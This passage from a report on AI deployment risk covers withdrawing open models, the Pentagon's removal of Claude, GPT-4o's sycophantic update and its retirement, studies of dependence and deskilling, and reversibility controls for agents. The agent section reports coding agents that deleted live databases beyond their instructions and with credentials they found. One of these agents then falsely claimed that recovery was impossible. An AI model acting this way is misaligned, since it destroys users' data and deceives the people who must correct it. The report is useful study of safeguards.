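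The weights followed on October 29, two days after the planned date. During the three-week preview before that, Mistral could have withdrawn the model completely, which it can't do now. But the preview had two weaknesses as a safeguard. Mistral had announced the release date before the tests were complete, and it did not say which results would lead it to withhold the weights. The model was also still in training during the preview, and CNA reported that testing with governments and companies had helped improve its performance. Because Mistral released the improved version, some of what the testers learned about the model's dangers may not apply to the weights that people can download.

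A hosted preview also shows how a model behaves with its filters in place, but people who download the weights can run the model without them. Mistral reported that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it measured among open models, but acknowledged that the model could still make real attacks easier. That rate is for the model as released, and someone could lower it by retraining the model.

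Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger one as a determined attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both areas. Compared with other open models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology. OpenAI took these results as support for publishing.

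A test like this suits an irreversible release because it estimates what people could do with a copy after removing its safeguards. A preview can also reveal misuse that the developer did not think to test for, such as the unspecified misuse Microsoft found with VibeVoice. But OpenAI's researchers could use only the methods and tools of 2025, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the model if better methods or tools show that its estimate was too low.

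## Removing a model from an organisation that relies on it: Claude at the Pentagon

Microsoft and Runway could not withdraw their models because other people held copies. When the US Department of Defense tried to stop using Anthropic's Claude in 2026, it could have switched the model off at any time, but its analysts and contractors needed it for their daily work. The removal took more than seven months, over five weeks longer than Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had allowed.

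### How Claude came into military use

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from one of two lawsuits over the removal, sets out the undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Defence contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government.

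The most important of these was probably Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs for the Pentagon to organise intelligence. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports, based on unnamed officials and contractors, that analysts collected satellite images and drone footage in Maven, then fed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that US forces also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

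Anthropic gave the Pentagon more control over Claude Gov than Fable 5's customers had over their model. Once Anthropic had handed Claude Gov to the department or a main contractor, it could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Its acceptable-use rules were contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon therefore ran little risk of losing Claude overnight.

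### The ban and the lawsuits

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI portal. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command".

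On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

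The law Hegseth first cited defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government normally applies the label to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a supporting memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic showed that it had no such access, and the government dropped the argument. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

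Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the first designation and the wider bans were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the needs of a military at war against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". It upheld that designation on September 25 by two votes to one.

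Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the Washington judges thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could, in theory, supply updates. That test would fit any company that sells a closed model, but it identifies a real form of dependence, since a customer can hold a working copy that nobody else can touch and still need the same supplier for every later version.

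Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the request was apparently still pending in early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while the California ruling still protects Anthropic against the wider ban.

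A court victory would not return Claude to the Pentagon. Lin ruled exactly six months after Hegseth's order. By then the Pentagon had moved most of its work elsewhere and would have to pay again to switch back. She also accepted that it could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

### Seven months of removal

Civilian agencies acted within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on February 27, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security used its firewalls to block staff from Anthropic's tools. Agencies still needed other ways to do the work they had used Claude for. On March 2 the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which would have been better done before the ban.

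On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. According to CBS News, the memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and contractors had the same 180 days to stop using Claude on defence work. Although the Pentagon had called Claude an unacceptable risk, Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that Davies could grant exemptions for mission-critical activities that had no viable alternative.

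Estimates of the time needed varied widely. Circlo, a news aggregator, relayed a range of 12 to 18 months, including certification of replacements, but the origin of that figure is unclear. It also reported that several agencies were deliberately going slowly because they expected a settlement. If so, their delay was sensible, because they could not recover money spent on moving and the negotiations had continued after the ban.

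On September 10, more than a week after the 180 days ran out, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved. He said the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5 the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. MeriTalk received the same statement (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*).

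The BBC's unnamed sources described a slower withdrawal. They said the department had still been using Claude in the previous week for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran, and that Claude was part of Maven. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. Palantir may have moved the main Maven functions off Claude while some analysts kept using it for other tasks, but no public evidence settles the question. Michael had a reason to make the transition look easy, and some of the contractors among the BBC's sources may have had a reason to make it look hard.

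Michael's later description of current use was also narrower than the Pentagon's statement. Asked on November 20 whether the department used Claude, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities" (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). His answer does not rule out other work, such as finding software flaws. The BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees had used Anthropic's Mythos models throughout the dispute, and Michael had said in May that the government was handling Mythos separately.

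### Why replacing it was slow

In February Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. In September Michael called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". Both statements can be true, because having other vendors does not mean having a replacement ready to use. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model for operations, cloud providers and the department's own staff test its security and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. A competitor's model presumably needs similar checks, and someone must then adapt the software and instructions written for Claude.

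Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the delay showed these systems "are not just plug and play". The war made replacing the tool harder because the department was still using it to fight.

The replacements were mainly OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, which joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on August 31 (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either, but he offered no measurements. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could do the work of four hours on government systems. The official's complaint was mostly about the portal, which didn't let users build agents or connect a model to their email. So people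 can lose a good deal in a switch even when the new model is as capable as the old one.

### What notice is worth

OpenAI gave a customer similar notice on August 28, 2026. SpaceX, whose AI business makes Grok, had bought the AI coding program Cursor. OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed a shutoff date of November 12, 76 days later.

Cursor was in some ways better prepared than the Pentagon. It already let programmers choose among models from several developers, so without OpenAI's models programmers would have fewer choices but could still use the product. In 76 days a company can test another model on its own tasks, rewrite instructions that depended on the old one, and warn its customers, but it could not complete an 18-month security vetting.

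Unlike Cursor, the Pentagon could decide when to stop using Claude. It held a copy of the model and had set its own deadline, so it could miss the deadline and keep working. A company that uses a hosted model has to stop when the supplier ends access, and so do its own customers, although they have no part in the dispute. Some notice is still far better than none, as Fable 5's users found in June, but it helps most when the company has already done the slow parts of switching.

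### Making it cheaper to leave

One way to do this is to put a layer of software between the organisation's programs and the model, so that staff can change models in one place. The layer costs money to build and maintain, and it works best if programs avoid features that only one supplier offers, which are often the most useful. Even with this layer, instructions tuned to Claude may produce worse results with ChatGPT. Maven was already passing data to more than one language model, according to the BBC's sources, which may be why Michael could say that its work moved early.

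A second supplier is much more useful if it already does some of the real work. Suppose keeping one costs a company $200,000 a year in testing, integration and lost discounts. An unprepared switch would cost $5 million, and a switch to a supplier already in use would cost $1 million. The second supplier then pays for itself if the chance of a forced switch is above 5% a year, since 5% of the $4 million saved is $200,000. Managers who expect a ban or cut-off once in 50 years would reasonably skip it, but they may be counting too few events, because developers also retire models routinely, as Mistral did in September. Two suppliers also give less protection if they run on the same cloud.

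The organisation should also keep its own data and tests, including the instructions it wrote, examples of good and bad answers, and a set of tasks for judging any new model. The Pentagon had some of this, because it ran its own evaluations and Anthropic could not see its prompts. The people who know the work best have to take time to write the tests and revise them as the work changes. This effort seems to produce nothing while the current model performs well. But without the tests, a company that switches models in a day can take months to find out what got worse.

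Manual procedures protect against losing every model at once, but practising them takes working hours and reduces the savings that justified buying the AI. Firms also gradually lose the ability to work manually as experienced people leave and skills fade. The BBC's sources valued Claude for sorting quantities of information that analysts probably could not get through by hand, so a realistic manual plan has to list the work that would stop. Few managers want to write that list, since it can look like an admission that the organisation is understaffed.

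Limits on critical uses keep the model out of work that cannot tolerate its removal. They are the easiest measure to maintain but can sacrifice the most benefit, because critical work is often where a good model helps most. At the Pentagon, the supplier proposed the limits, the customer rejected them as interference, and the dispute led to the model's removal. A customer that sets its own limits can change them without a dispute, but it may also drop them more quickly under pressure.

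### Rules that require an exit plan

Financial firms in the European Union have to do some of this by law. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires most banks, insurers and similar firms to have exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. They must document and test their plans, identify alternatives, and be able to move their data to another provider or back in-house without disrupting their business. Contracts for these services must include a transition period in which the provider keeps supplying them. The Act requires firms to weigh the risk of depending too heavily on one provider, but does not make them pay for a second.

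In April 2025, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22 told civilian agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI. It recommends contract terms on transferring knowledge, moving data and models, and transparent pricing. The memorandum exempts AI bought as part of national security systems, which would include much of the military's use of Claude. Such terms might have made the removal quicker, but they could not have supplied an approved replacement.

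Amodei had offered several times to help move the Pentagon off Claude, and Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. A bank can't threaten its supplier in this way, so its contract has to provide for a transition period. If a government orders the supplier to stop, as happened in June, the exit plan has to work without the supplier's help.

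## How quickly people come to depend on AI: GPT-4o and studies of taking AI away

The Pentagon came to need Claude within about two years. Individual people can come to rely on a model sooner, as OpenAI learned with GPT-4o, which it added to ChatGPT in May 2024. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o in about a day. When it removed the whole model in August 2025, subscribers protested so strongly that OpenAI gave it back within a week. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT conversations in February 2026.

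### A flattering update, withdrawn in days

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the fault may have reached a very large number of people within days.

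During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes reward agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this score and several other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. That was predictable, because the model's fault was that it was too flattering. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for flattery and relied on the favourable user results. In the terms of the earlier pilot example, the detection probability *d* for this hazard was close to zero. A larger pilot that measured only approval would have led to the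 same wrong conclusion with more confidence. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

The rollback was easy because OpenAI still had the previous version and could restore it without users having to do anything. Apart from the small test group, nobody had used the update for more than about five days, and the rollback returned people to the model they already knew. In June 2025, OpenAI also rolled back an update to a smaller model, o4-mini. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it did so less than a week after release because automated monitors had flagged more of the model's content than before.

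### GPT-4o removed, restored and retired

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out that OpenAI gave no notice period, so people lost the older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5. By then GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for about 15 months.

Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Another user, quoted by Fortune (2025), compared the overnight change to losing "a piece of stability, solace, and love". On August 8 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o while the company watched how much they used it (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). VentureBeat reported that by August 12 it was again a default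 option on every paid plan, starting at $20 a month. Free users did not get it back.

Some of the anger was probably about GPT-5 itself. Altman admitted that the software that chooses which version of GPT-5 answers a question had failed for part of the launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". But he also said that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier kinds of technology. According to ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5*, he called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that users "depended on in their workflows".

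Altman estimated that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT. If 500 million people use it each week, even one in a thousand would be 500,000 people. Withdrawing a model this widely used can therefore harm many people even when almost all users are fine.

OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said some subscribers had wanted more time to move important uses, such as developing creative ideas, and had preferred the older model's warmth. It had since tried to give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and let users adjust their tone. Most users had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% still chose GPT-4o each day.

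That figure probably understates how many people still wanted the model. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) pointed out that only paid subscribers could choose a model. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose. A daily count also leaves out people who used GPT-4o once a week for something they cared about.

Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any removal. Most subscribers got 15 days, although they had known since August that GPT-4o might be removed. Business and education customers could use it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface. In May 2026 OpenAI gave longer notice, 90 days before retiring its o3 model and 30 days before retiring GPT-4.5.

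OpenAI could restore GPT-4o quickly in August because it still had the weights. Removing the model was hard because users had had 15 months to become attached to it and build working habits around it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that GPT-4o was known for its people-pleasing style even after the April rollback, and Altman suggested that this style was one reason people had become attached to it. If so, the same fault can get a model through its pilot and then make it harder to withdraw.

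### What usage figures leave out

ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022 and had 500 million weekly users by April 2025, an average gain of about 17 million a month. At that rate, a fault that went unnoticed for three months would reach about 50 million people who started using ChatGPT after the fault appeared. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Microsoft survey that suggested three quarters of knowledge workers already used language models in their jobs.

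These figures show how many people a withdrawal would affect, but not how badly. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe each week counts the same as someone who runs a business on it. A person who uses AI out of habit works more slowly without it for a while but can still do the job. A person attached to one model may lose no ability and still find that a better model does not replace it. Someone who has lost a skill, or never learned it, needs practice, and an organisation that has let staff go has to hire and train new people. The dental practice that dismissed its receptionist might send its model fewer messages than a student does in an evening, but it would take much longer to recover from losing it.

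Oh and colleagues asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea how often they used them each day, and scored their dependence with a questionnaire on a scale from 6 to 36. The four heaviest users, who used the models at least 21 times a day, scored 21.5 on average. The two lightest, who used them six to ten times a day, scored 25 and 26. Ten people are far too few to establish a pattern, but a company that judged these users' dependence by their activity would have ranked them mostly in the wrong order.

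### Four days without a chatbot

The ten then agreed to stop using language models for four consecutive working days. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. They kept a diary of the moments when they wanted to use a model, and Oh and colleagues interviewed each of them for about an hour afterwards.

Participants had often underestimated how long their work would take without AI. The English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked late, and others put tasks off or dropped them. One stopped polishing her English in messages to her professor. Several found searching the web tiring because they had to choose keywords and compare results themselves. They were also reluctant to ask people for help because they feared being a burden. Two who did ask found people more helpful than the models.

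Some of what participants described sounds like lost skill. All ten said using language models had held back their learning, and the software developer called himself someone "who can't even catch a bug". But participants also said they understood their work better without AI and felt more ownership of it. Oh and colleagues think the difficulties arose because people had reorganised their work around a tool that was always there, as they do around roads or search engines, and that its absence revealed this reliance rather than a decline in skill.

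This interpretation is plausible, but the study could not test it. Nobody measured the quality or quantity of the participants' work before or during the four days, there was no comparison group, and Oh and colleagues had picked people who scored as dependent. The 200 diary entries were exactly the minimum the rules required, at five a day from each participant, so they don't measure how often people missed AI. One participant told the interviewers that she could now start on things she had been putting off. People can postpone work for four days if they know when the tool will return, but a permanent withdrawal would force them to do the work another way or abandon it.

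An earlier and larger test came in spring 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used GitHub records of over 8,000 people to compare the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries. They estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also turned to tools that get around internet blocks, so the recovery partly reflects people regaining access to AI and does not show that they learned to do without it. ChatGPT was only four months old, so the drop may have come more from the sudden disruption than from lasting dependence.

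Oh and colleagues' participants gave up every language model at once, while Hua's programmers lost only Fable 5. Losing every model is much closer to what would happen in a general outage or under a ban on AI in some kind of work.

### Developers who would not work without AI

Researchers who want to know what people lose without AI have to find people willing to give it up, and this is getting harder. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, had this problem while studying how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. The programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for, then compared how long the two groups of tasks took.

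In METR's first experiment, with data from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR started a second in August 2025, with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. More people than before were unwilling to do half their work without AI, even though METR would pay them to work on tasks they had chosen themselves. Of the participants, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

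These choices distorted the measurement. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on seven of them and eight hours on the other three, so it saves 31 of the 100 hours. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the experiment, the researchers measure a saving of only 10%. In METR's data, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR considers the figures unreliable and probably too low, and it is changing the design of the study.

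The refusals are only rough evidence of dependence. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it thinks also put people off. The programmers had a median of ten years' experience, so they could presumably still write code by hand and may simply have disliked doing it. Their reluctance also doesn't show that AI was helping them, because METR's earlier study found that programmers can be quite wrong about how much AI speeds them up.

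METR could still compare work with and without AI in early 2025, but by early 2026 it no longer trusted the comparison. Organisations that want to know how withdrawing AI would affect them should therefore measure this early, before staff begin to object to working without it.

### Do doctors lose the skill?

The most direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that could become cancer. AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, is a standard measure of quality. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

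Four Polish centres introduced an AI program for colonoscopy in late 2021, as part of a trial that switched it on or off automatically depending on the day. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the program arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors did them all, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who get used to the program become less attentive and feel less responsible when it is off.

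However, other things also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. The decline was largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may mostly have missed less serious ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, found no other study with direct evidence of clinicians losing skills through AI, and called this one an early signal.

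Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates in the two countries are not directly comparable.

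| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced doctors in Poland (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced doctors in Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors in Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more growths with AI. After the AI was gone, their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, returned to about its original level, with no lasting gain or loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last.

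The Norwegian study was planned in advance and took the AI away completely, which makes it the better test of a withdrawal. But it was small, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because a fall of between 11% and 24% would fit both. The Polish doctors' odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%, with a confidence interval from 11% to 47%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the plausible range runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. These doctors also got no measurable benefit from their AI program, so they may never have relied on it much.

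The Polish figures also show why it can be hard to judge whether an AI tool is worth keeping. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the program arrived. Afterwards they found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it, so the AI seems to help only when the earlier rate is left out. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in the same way, if the doctors had grown used to it and did worse without it. A hospital that no longer has its old figures could not notice the decline, and would conclude that removing the AI would harm patients.

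### When dependence is acceptable

Dependence on a useful tool is normal. Participants in Oh and colleagues' study compared working without AI to living without a car, Google or a robot vacuum cleaner, and few people think anyone should practise doing without those. Most users seem to adapt to losing a particular model. The great majority of ChatGPT's users moved to GPT-5.2 when it was offered, and the programmers Hua studied merged about as much code after they lost Fable 5. If a close substitute is always available, losing one model does little harm, and people could use their time for something more useful than preserving old skills.

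This argument is strong for habit and for the loss of a single model, but weaker when the substitutes fail together. In November 2025 an outage at Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. A legal ban on AI for some purpose would also remove every substitute at once. Electricity is a similar case, since societies accept depending on it but hospitals still keep generators for outages.

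Losing a skill can also do harm when the AI remains available. A programmer who cannot find a bug without AI cannot easily tell when the AI has written one, and a doctor who looks less carefully may miss what the program misses. How much an organisation should spend on keeping a skill depends partly on how often it needs people to catch the AI's mistakes. A travel company can probably let its staff forget how to write advertisements by hand, but a hospital has more reason to keep its doctors practised at spotting problems themselves, even if it never expects to lose the AI.

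A hospital or company can find out whether its staff are losing a skill by recording how well they do before AI arrives and scheduling some work without it afterwards. The Polish researchers could detect a decline only because the centres had records from before they introduced the AI program and switched it off on set days. However, patients examined on the days without AI may get a worse examination if the AI helps. The employer also has to choose the days and tasks itself, because if it asks for volunteers, the people who depend on AI most will tend to stay out, as they did in METR's experiment.

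## Agents whose actions can be undone

An agent's mistake may be permanent if, for example, it deletes data that nobody has copied. People therefore have to decide what an agent may do, and what to back up, before it acts.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with an agent from Replit. Replit lets customers create software by describing it in ordinary language. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

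Despite the warnings, the agent still had permission to change the live database, because Replit used a single database for both testing and real data. Lemkin had not realised this. When some of its searches returned nothing, the agent ran commands that destroyed the database's contents. According to SaaStr, Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a freeze, so Lemkin had to rely on the agent to follow his instructions.

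The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version and a rollback was impossible. This was false, and he recovered the data himself. SaaStr calls the statement part of an attempt to conceal the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said instead that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget. Either way, a customer who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed.

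PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its live database on April 24, 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, the agent had been working on a task in the test environment. It found a token (a key that lets a program use an account) on a developer's machine. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the agent treated the deletion as a step towards fixing something unrelated.

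Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the outage lasted 30 hours. Rental firms lost bookings, and some could not find records for people who had arrived to collect cars. PocketOS's staff rebuilt what they could by hand until Railway recovered all the data. Lemkin had restored his database without help, but PocketOS had to wait for Railway.

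### Limiting what an agent can reach

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a post quoted by The Daily WTF that his company had created the token only to add and remove web addresses, and that Railway had not warned it that the token could also delete live data. Abdelwahab largely accepts Crane's criticism, and concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens steered people towards more access than they needed. Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but this one gave access to the whole account. If the token had covered only the test environment, the agent could have damaged only test data.

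Narrow permissions take effort, since somebody has to work out what each task requires, and the agent will stop whenever it needs a permission it lacks. Railway now offers a connection for AI tools that uses keys that soon expire and lets the customer choose at sign-in which projects the tool can reach. This makes the safer option less work, which probably matters more than advising customers to be careful.

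Replit responded to Lemkin's loss by separating test data from live data, and each published app now has a development database and a live one. Replit's agent can edit the development database but can only read the live one, usually through a read-only copy. When a customer publishes an update, changes to the structure of the development database, such as a deleted column, carry over to the live one. Replit first flags changes that could remove data and lets the customer try them on a temporary copy, then waits for approval. The customer can still approve a mistake. For example, a customer who renames a column and does not confirm the new name when Replit asks will lose the column's contents.

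Separate databases help only if the permissions are separate too. PocketOS had distinct test and live environments, but the same token worked in both. An agent can also confuse the two environments. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 5 did so and backups saved only part of the data.

An agent with read-only access to customer records cannot damage them, but if it can also send messages, it could reveal them to someone outside the company.

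### Saved copies, delays and approvals

An operator who saves the earlier state can reverse many mistakes if the agent cannot also delete the saved copy. Crane said Railway stored backups on the same volume (a unit of storage) as the live data, so one request removed both, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Abdelwahab replied that the request only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. This difference affected the final outcome, but it did not help the rental firms in the first 30 hours, because PocketOS could not see the backups and so could not use them.

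People also need to know how to restore a copy without asking the agent. SaaStr recommends that companies verify their recovery procedures independently. Lemkin would have been less alarmed if he had done this.

A delay before an action takes effect gives people time to cancel it. Railway already kept data deleted through its website for 48 hours, but it deleted data at once when a program sent the request directly. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on May 1 that both kinds of deletion now have the 48-hour window. Replit keeps a removed live database for seven days, though the customer has to ask support staff to restore it.

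Delaying deletions is simple because nobody has to predict which ones will turn out to be mistakes, but it helps only if someone notices a mistake in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive on Friday evening, a 48-hour window closes on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. Delays can also cause confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the Railway customer meirelon saw a deleted volume still listed, concluded that the request had failed, and kept repeating it. And a company that has stored private data by mistake may want it deleted immediately.

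Human approval takes more of people's time than any other precaution, because someone has to review each request whether or not anything is wrong. It is most useful for actions that nobody can reverse. If an agent asks before every small edit, people may start approving requests without reading them, including important ones.

### Reversibility Classes

To use approvals this way, operators need to know which actions people can undo. Waghmare and Sufi propose a five-level scale called Reversibility Classes in *Can You Undo It?*, published in November 2026.

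| Class | What people can undo | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading rows from a database | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | The agent or its operator can put the earlier state back exactly | Saving a new version of code in Git, a version-control program | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table, which someone can delete again | Ask, or spend from a budget approved in advance |
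| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that may hold unsaved text | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or make up for it | Sending private information to an outsider | Never act without a person's authorisation |

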